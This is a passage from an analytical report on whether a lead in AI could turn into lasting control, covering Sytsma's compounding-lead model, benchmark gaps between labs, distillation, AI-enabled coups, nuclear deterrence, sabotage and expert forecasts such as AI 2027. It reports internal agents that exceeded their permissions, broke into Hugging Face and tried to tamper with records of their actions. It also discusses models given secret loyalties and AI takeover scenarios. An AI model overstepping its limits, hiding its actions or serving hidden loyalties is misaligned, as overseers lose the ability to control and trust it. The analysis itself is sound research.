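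Davidson later added that the company would have much better AI than this by the end of a software intelligence explosion, so faster doubling was more plausible than he had first thought. A company's managers can also refuse any sale that would help a competitor, which is harder for a country because it contains many businesses that want to sell. But the company would need to complete an extraordinary industrial expansion before a rival or the government responded.

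### RAND's model of compounding leads

RAND economist Tobias Sytsma has tested the question on a more detailed model, with two competing blocs of countries. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses the title phrase for a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks four gaps between the blocs:

- the quality of their AI technology
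- how widely they have put AI to work, which Sytsma calls deployment
- their stock of chips, data centres and other AI hardware
- their income, which depends on the other gaps and on ordinary capital such as factories

In the simplest version hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Once any initial head start has ended, two equations determine whether the lead lasts. Let *T* be the gap in technology and *D* the gap in deployment, both measured on a logarithmic scale:

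**yearly change in T = a × T + b × D**

**yearly change in D = c × T + d × D**

If *a* is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology and the gap tends to close. If *a* is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up its own research enough to outweigh copying, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. *b* measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and *c* measures the extent to which better AI encourages wider use. *d* is always negative, because followers tend to catch up in deployment too.

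When *a* is negative, the lead still compounds if *b* × *c* is larger than *a* × *d*. In one of Sytsma's example scenarios, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by nearly a fifth a year on its own. But *b* and *c* are both 0.9, so *b* × *c* is 0.81 while *a* × *d* is only 0.04, and the lead grows. In another scenario, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The lead fades because *b* × *c* is 0.005, which is smaller than *a* × *d* at 0.0625. When *a* is positive, *a* × *d* is negative and the lead always compounds. In the model, an intelligence explosion therefore guarantees a lasting advantage, but a lasting advantage is also possible without one.

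In the full model, a richer bloc can also pull ahead by spending its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more from using it and become richer still. A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but can later protect its lead from a follower that can't afford to invest as much.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader began with a 3-, 6-, 12- or 24-month advantage, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. The computer drew most of the other values at random from wide ranges.

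| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead compounds, but income stays below 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The main cause was reinvestment in hardware in another 80 runs, and the loop between technology and deployment in the remaining two.

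The 51 percent depends on Sytsma's assumptions and is not an estimate of how likely such an outcome is. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. In these simulations a leader rarely became dominant without an explosion, though one may not be necessary.

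The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma took the possible speed-up of AI research from Eth and Davidson, then assumed that half of software progress affects the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after copying. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2. In the model, catching up also never gets easier as the gap widens, although a follower who is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that changing this would make leads compound less often, and could turn endless divergence into a very large but limited gap.

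The length of the head start made little difference to whether the lead faded. With fast investment, extending it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 percent, but about a fifth of leads faded in both cases. If the feedback is strong enough and nothing else disturbs the lead, even a small lead eventually becomes large.

Sytsma also let the follower try to slow the leader once the leader was five times richer. A moderate package of measures against the leader's research, chip supply and investment prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without an explosion, but only 6 percent of those with one. Even with an explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. The model is therefore more informative about long competition between states than about what a company could do with a lead of a few months.

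### How far apart the leaders are now

Public rankings show several companies close together at the top. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, combines nine sets of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's best model had 50. The next day Google took first place with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, and a new OpenAI model was second.

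Google's recovery shows how quickly a large company can catch up. In mid-August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) said Google still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google's new flagship model had not yet appeared. At the end of that month, Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points more than Google's previous flagship on the older version of the index and tied with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google was in first place four weeks later.

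Chinese companies are further behind, but not by much on everyday tasks. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports a ranking for the second week of November, based on blind votes by users. Google led, and the best Chinese models were about 40 points lower, which means users would prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time.

Most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2025 that these models were about three months behind the best closed ones. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months. The gap is longer for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute found it to be four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI later estimated six to seven.

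The measured gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index based mostly on private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models rose from 3 points to 12. Rankings based on public tests may therefore make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

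Kokotajlo's distinction between two kinds of lead applies here too. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that it had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. A follower can be a few months behind in time but far behind in capability, especially just after the leader has made a jump.

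This matters more if progress speeds up. The four-month delay reported by Epoch AI corresponded to 8 points on its index of AI ability. If the leaders began to improve three times as fast and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to about 24 points. If the followers instead stayed 8 points behind, the delay would shrink to about six weeks. The gap is likely to grow if copying takes a fixed amount of time, for instance because people have to do it, while the delay is likely to shrink if followers can also use AI to copy faster. So far the delay has been roughly stable, but the period since AI began to speed up research noticeably is too short to show which is happening.

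Kokotajlo originally estimated that a four-month lead would be decisive only if the world were changing about 100 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since last year. This measures something different, but it gives no sign of a change on that scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also much less than four months apart, at least in the models they have released.

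### What rivals can copy and what companies keep back

Followers learn some methods from what the leader announces. Davidson's example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1's results improved with more computing power per answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced one, R1, by copying and improving on American training techniques.

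A follower can also use *distillation*, in which it gives the leader's model a large number of tasks, records how that model solves them and trains its own model to do the same. The follower needs no access to the leader's code and doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's experiments. If the leader sells its model to the public, it can try to detect and block distillation, but it cannot hide the answers from its own customers.

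Copies have become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could also turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

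Computing power is much harder to copy. A rival that stole the leader's best model would have equally good AI researchers, but with a tenth of the chips it could run only about a tenth as many. This is why the company in Davidson's scenario buys up chips as soon as it is ahead, and why he sees export controls as the most realistic way for one group of countries to outgrow another. As AI does more of the research, the number of chips a company has will matter more relative to what its staff know.

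A company can stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself. Rivals would then have to rely on spies, former employees and their own research. Companies already restrict some models. Google at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers therefore could not evaluate it. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model because of its hacking ability, not to protect a research lead, but the effect is similar because outsiders cannot measure such a model or easily learn from it. A company could therefore have a large lead that public rankings do not show.

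Companies have more reason to keep models internal as AI gets better at research. The same chips can serve customers or run experiments, and a model that speeds up its owner's research may be worth more than the revenue from selling it. Company leaders are aware of this. According to Fortune, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better programming ability was a step towards AI that can improve itself, and urged DeepMind to make its models the "primary developers" of code.

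While three companies keep overtaking one another within weeks, competition pushes each to release its best models, because any that stopped would soon lose customers to the other two. A company with a six-month lead could keep its newest model for its own research and sell the one from six months earlier, which would still be as good as anything its rivals had. Competition is therefore likely to erode small leads, but a company that got far enough ahead could keep its best models secret, which would help it stay ahead.

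## Could a technological lead become lasting control?

To turn a large lead in AI into lasting control, an organisation would have to decide to take power, find a way to do so, and defeat or win over everyone who resisted. It would then have to stop its rivals from recovering.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examines this question through the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States could have threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others proposed at the time. It could also have used its bombs to bargain for a world authority with sole control of nuclear weapons, and in 1946 it tried something close to this with the Baruch Plan. An international body would have controlled nuclear technology, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet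 Union refused because it expected its opponents to outvote it. The United States did not turn to force, which might well have failed, since it had only about nine bombs that year.

According to Katja Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. One reason is that it may be more willing to take risks. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of multiplying an actor's resources by a thousand and dividing them by a thousand. An actor that values resources in proportion to their amount should accept, because it can expect to end up with about 500 times what it has now. An actor that cares equally about every tenfold gain or loss would expect no benefit. A participant in Grace's discussion thought the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of world dominance and its own destruction. An AI that wanted the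 resources of the whole reachable universe might accept it.

People also have moral scruples, know that revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and have to fear one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, of whom sixty could take power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, so everyone has a reason to keep the existing rules. An AI with a single set of goals would have no partners to fear. Conquest might also take far fewer lives and resources. A leader that could disarm every other country without hurting anyone would be more tempted than the United States was in 1946, and might even consider doing so a duty.

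The contrast between people and AI is greatest if the AI has its own goals and always seeks more resources. An AI that reliably followed its operators' instructions would be about as cautious or reckless as they are, and people aren't dependably cautious. Hitler controlled most of Europe in 1941 and still invaded the Soviet Union. Grace also points out that AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners may control different copies.

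### Military and economic dominance

One participant in Grace's discussion compared a leader in AI to the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men with better technology overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that the Spanish depended on disease, hostages and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI could find allies as well. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, in which the AI advised one side and somehow ended up in charge.

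This answer makes it easier to see how an actor without an army could win a war. But the Aztecs had never seen the Spanish before, whereas governments have had years to think about AI. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but that he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

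Military victory also does not guarantee lasting control. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then kept well over 100,000 troops in Iraq for years to fight an insurgency. Governing a hostile population takes many people who follow orders, or machines that can replace them.

An organisation could instead try to become so rich that others depended on it, by outgrowing the rest of the world or by controlling goods nobody else could make. The British East India Company is the closest precedent for a business. It began as a trading firm and by the early nineteenth century ruled much of India with a private army of about 260,000 men. But it held its powers under a charter from the British state, which took over its territory in 1858 after a rebellion.

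A leader's wealth would not by itself disarm its rivals. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A leader that produced 99 percent of the world's output could still face several states it could not safely attack. It would dominate them in most negotiations, but it would not be a singleton unless it could prevent them from threatening its position.

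### Taking over an existing state

An organisation that took control of a powerful state would gain an army and legal authority without having to build them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make seizing a state much easier by removing the need for human cooperation. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. After a successful coup, a ruler still needs officials to run the country and police to enforce the law. If AI could do these jobs, people could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to do them.

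A head of state might begin by openly ordering the armed forces to automate quickly and insisting that the new systems obey the head of state above all. An AI company's leaders, or a few of its staff, could secretly train its models to serve them while appearing to serve customers. If those models helped to train their successors, or if the armed forces bought them, the hidden loyalty could spread to systems that nobody suspected. A small group could also keep the best models for itself and use them to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons. The models would do the work of a huge staff of experts without leaking the plan.

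Some of this depends on machines that don't yet exist in large numbers, such as robots that can guard a city. An elected leader who dismantled checks on power one at a time would need such machines less. AI that could do office work might be enough to replace the officials who would otherwise object, resign or talk to journalists. Chan and colleagues also mention a method that requires no robots, in which people with secret access to the best AI systems use them to persuade key decision-makers.

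Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several parts of government to have access to the same capabilities, so that no single office can outmatch the others. These measures would be more useful against a conspiracy inside a company than against a government that trained its own models and chose its own inspectors.

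A successful coup would also give the group control of only one country. If it took over the United States, it would still have to deal with China, though it would control the American nuclear arsenal as well as the leading AI companies.

### Nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes dominance below the nuclear level from a "strategic monopoly". A state with the first could win conventional wars and cyber conflicts, but its rivals could still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. To gain a monopoly, it would have to remove that threat, perhaps by using AI to find submarines and mobile launchers, disable command systems and intercept missiles.

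An organisation trying to disarm a nuclear-armed rival would need to succeed almost perfectly. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of them on the ground and intercepted 90 percent of the rest, six would still reach their targets. The attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, and its rivals could respond to signs of danger by building more missiles, adding decoys or preparing to launch sooner. Even if an AI's simulations predicted success with high confidence, the people in charge would risk losing several cities if the simulations were wrong.

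Nuclear weapons are a strong obstacle to open conquest but a weak one to a takeover from within, because deterrence works best against an attack that the victim can recognise. A leader that gained influence through trade, persuasion or a coup might never give another state a clear reason to fire.

### Sabotage by rivals

A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might act before the leader was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues base a proposal called *mutual assured AI malfunction* on this possibility. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or damage equipment, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because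 neither could survive it.

Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which came up in Grace's discussion, shows that states sometimes attack a rival's technology before it is ready. It also shows a weakness of such attacks, because Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme, whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Critics doubt that sabotage could provide stable deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is. The same data centre can serve customers one day and automate research the next, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An attack might also achieve little if the leader had copied its models to other sites. Deterrence by sabotage also requires a state to strike first, possibly against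 a nuclear power, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats less dangerous. This is convincing for covert sabotage, which takes few resources and is easy to deny, but much less so for bombing.

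Whether rivals could respond in time also depends on the speed of the takeoff. If progress took years, they could watch the leader's data centres grow and issue warnings. If a software explosion took only a few months and ran on existing chips, they might see nothing unusual until it was too late. Chan and colleagues still list pre-emptive action among the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because the prospect of a decisive lead could be enough to provoke it.

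### State power over companies

A company would have to deal with its own government before any foreign one. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense moved to cut off Anthropic, which officials called a "supply chain risk", and to make its suppliers do the same. The government could hurt the company, but parts of it wanted the company's product too much to stop using it. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of that department, was using Anthropic's most powerful model in April.

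In June the White House restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model. The legal basis was contested, but allied users, including Britain's AI Security Institute, lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts did too. By August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was saying the NSA wanted access to "all the models" through a voluntary testing programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

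Code-breaking gives a government a particularly strong reason to step in. For example, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It reportedly made the request some weeks before the news came out on 3 December 2026.

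In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published two days later, the companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

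The details remain disputed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. But on 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei also reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

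The government responded before the companies had a usable attack, which counts against the idea that a laboratory could surprise everyone. But it knew about the weaknesses because the companies disclosed them. A company that planned to use its discoveries to seize power would have kept them secret, as Tegmark's Omega Team does. Anthropic and OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, since their own systems rely on the same encryption, which they now plan to replace by mid-2027. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a company that wanted to defy its government would act.

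Two companies also found such weaknesses independently within a few months, so neither was the only one able to find them. The NSA, a code-breaking agency, now knows about flaws that the public does not. Government control may therefore move a dangerous advantage from a company to a state without removing it. VandeHei compares the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models. If so, officials see more of the companies' work than outsiders realise, but outsiders can't check how officials use that power.

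*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that national intelligence director Jay Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to American leadership. A company that cooperated closely enough could lose independence to its government but also gain influence over it. The most plausible candidate for world domination may therefore be a company and a state working together, with no clear line between them.

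### Dissent inside the organisation

Staff can also refuse to help. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Staff therefore have real power over an AI company, although OpenAI's employees used theirs to restore a leader.

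Employees have power because they are hard to replace. As AI takes over research, fewer people need to know what a project is for, and a threat to resign becomes less serious. A leader who wanted to keep a plan secret would therefore have a reason besides speed to automate the work.

The AI might not obey either. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents hacking tests that each was supposed to do alone. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. They weren't trying to overthrow anyone, but their behaviour shows how risky it would be for a ruler to replace an army with AI, since there would be no human soldiers to turn to if the machines stopped obeying.

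### How long would a singleton last?

Most regimes end because of foreign enemies, internal revolts or struggles over who should rule next. A singleton would have no foreign enemies. Bostrom suggests that one could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. People die and their successors want different things, but a digital system can store many exact copies of its goals and correct any that change. A human dictator could use such a system to keep the same laws in force after their own death.

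Preserving a goal is easier than preserving control, though. A ruling AI would still have to interpret old instructions in situations their writers never imagined, and comparing its copies wouldn't reveal a mistake they all shared. A participant in Grace's discussion also doubted that a singleton could find every rival AI hidden in a small niche. Another answered that it wouldn't need to if it could limit how powerful they became, for instance by restricting their computing power. Limiting rivals would be easier on one planet than across several star systems. A message takes over four years to reach the nearest star, so a singleton that wanted to control distant colonies would have to send its means of enforcement with the colonists.

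### Would a singleton be bad?

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that rival powers can get trapped in contests that none of them wants. Arms races are expensive even if they never lead to war. A race to colonise space could waste enormous resources, because each competitor would use up fuel and materials to arrive first. Competition might also favour ways of life that are efficient but miserable. A singleton could prevent these outcomes by setting limits that nobody could escape.

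Separate states can sometimes do this too. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But states can leave a treaty when it no longer suits them. In 2019, for example, the United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. So Bostrom is right that a singleton could guarantee more than any treaty can.

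Bostrom's argument is less persuasive for a singleton that emerges from an AI race. The attempt to create it would itself be an arms race, and he acknowledges that using force against powerful opponents could be costly. He also lists, among the disasters a singleton could prevent, a state or small elite gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm everyone else. In the fast-takeoff scenario, that state or elite might become the singleton. His solution is to create a singleton in advance, so that it could share the benefits more fairly, but governments would have to agree to this before they knew who would win.

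The argument against a singleton is that if it failed, there would be no outside state to limit the damage. In a divided world, other states can overtake a failing one, take in its refugees, offer a better example or intervene. About three million people left East Germany before it closed the border in Berlin in 1961, and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could guard against stagnation by keeping a variety of societies within it. People could then compare them and move to the better ones. But this variety would last only as long as the central power allowed it, so it would protect against honest mistakes but not against a ruler who wanted to abolish it.

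A stronger reply is that outside correction works only for disasters that stay local, and a divided world also faces global ones. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could ruin every country at once, leaving no healthy neighbour to help. However, independent states can still form a common authority later, whereas people under a stable tyranny could not choose to become independent again. This is a reason to wait, provided that the rivals can avoid a global catastrophe in the meantime.

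## How close do experts think this is?

Someone who says a fast takeoff is close may mean that AI will soon do AI research by itself, that an intelligence explosion will follow, or that one actor will end up dominant. Experts agree most about the first claim. Many expect AI to take over most of the research within a few years, and even prominent sceptics accept that its share is growing. Experts are divided on whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Few have forecast whether one actor will become dominant, and those who discuss it disagree about whether anyone could keep a lead long enough to do so.

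### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven had written papers on the subject, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

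Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects.

Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to produce self-improving AI. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the need for AI to have original ideas or to recognise which ideas are good. Company researchers also said their leaders encouraged them to talk about self-improving AI, whereas one academic said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

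A group this small can show what reasons researchers have for their views, but not how many researchers hold each view. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and someone who thinks self-improving AI is a waste of time has little reason to spend an hour discussing it. Field and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported, so some participants may have changed their minds.

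### When will AI do the research?

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about a more distant milestone, when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching this milestone by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

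These dates depend heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. The survey is also three years old.

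Recent forecasts about AI research itself give much earlier dates. One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double about five more times, once every four months, before reaching 40 hours of human work. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, and Chan and colleagues extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The table compares these dates with OpenAI's target.

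| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A company researcher, interviewed in 2025 | AI completes 40-hour software tasks | About spring 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leads research inside Anthropic | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | AI research is plausibly close to fully automated at Anthropic | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects that take an expert several months | Mid-2028 |

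The forecasts give similar dates, but they are not independent, because both the company researcher and Chan and colleagues rely on METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an AI succeeds about half the time. It doubled roughly every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Getting from one-day tasks to projects of about three working months takes six doublings, which is a year and a half at the faster rate and three and a half years at the slower one.

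Todd's extrapolation is closer to the question because it uses data from inside a company. But Claude did almost none of that research independently until spring 2026, and a few months of rapid growth are weak evidence of how long the hardest tasks will take. Chan and colleagues, who are more cautious than Todd, expect AI to automate most of the work within a few years and say that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously".

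The companies are working towards this goal deliberately. A post included in the introduction to Naam's essay quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as ranking self-improving AI far above every other priority, including models that sell. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", according to Scientific American. Two or three thousand days from then would be between 2030 and 2033. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, and his introduction to the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) calls it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

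A company's target is not a neutral forecast, but company leaders have recently predicted AI progress better than outsiders have. In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had expected too little progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other kinds of question) had been furthest off. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

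Mathematics is another example. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it at most 30 percent. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

This record is a good reason to distrust the late dates but a weaker reason to believe the early ones. Forecasters can underestimate test scores and revenue without predicting too late a date for AI to manage research that nobody can score automatically.

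### AI 2027 and its record

The best-known forecast that covers both automation and what follows is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It takes the form of a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to develop the next. The scenario gives the resulting speed-up in algorithmic progress, compared with what people could achieve without AI:

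| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but unreliable programmer | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | About 50 times |

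China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, so even in this story the leader cannot keep all its work to itself. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the first, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain, design a common successor and eventually kill almost everyone. In the second, the American government moves most of the other American AI companies' computing power to OpenBrain, a small committee takes charge, and the story finishes with a world government under American control. Both endings come close to a singleton, though in the first no human organisation controls it.

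Kokotajlo and his co-authors never regarded 2027 as certain, and by the time they published AI 2027, his median date was 2028. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected less help from AI that could do only part of the job.

Evidence from 2026 counts against that reason for delay, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's twofold speed-up to AI that was still assisting people. Mowshowitz says this speed-up came several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

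METR measured overall progress while the scenario refers to algorithms, so comparing them requires a conversion. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software. If AI raised Anthropic's overall pace to 1.8 times the old one, entirely through better software, then software progress became 2.6 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure for January 2027. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-times overall speed-up, the same calculation gives about 1.6 times, which matches the scenario's figure for early 2026. Events could therefore be slightly ahead of the scenario or more than half a year behind it.

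The scenario looks worse on competition. Judging by released models, no company has had OpenBrain's clear lead.

A related survey asked people in early 2025 to forecast AI progress over the year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the typical forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives that date some support, but the survey could not test the large speed-ups that *AI 2027* expects later, because nobody had yet automated much research in the year it covered.

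### Will an explosion follow?

Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority said this was at least about as likely as not, which is far from a consensus. The question applies only once AI does this work, so a respondent could find the argument convincing and still not expect such an acceleration for decades.

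The interviewed researchers were similarly divided. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 mentioned technical constraints that made them doubt explosive growth. Eleven cited computing power and five cited data. One company researcher thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and criticised the "all or nothing view" in which it does not happen today and then one day somebody makes it work.

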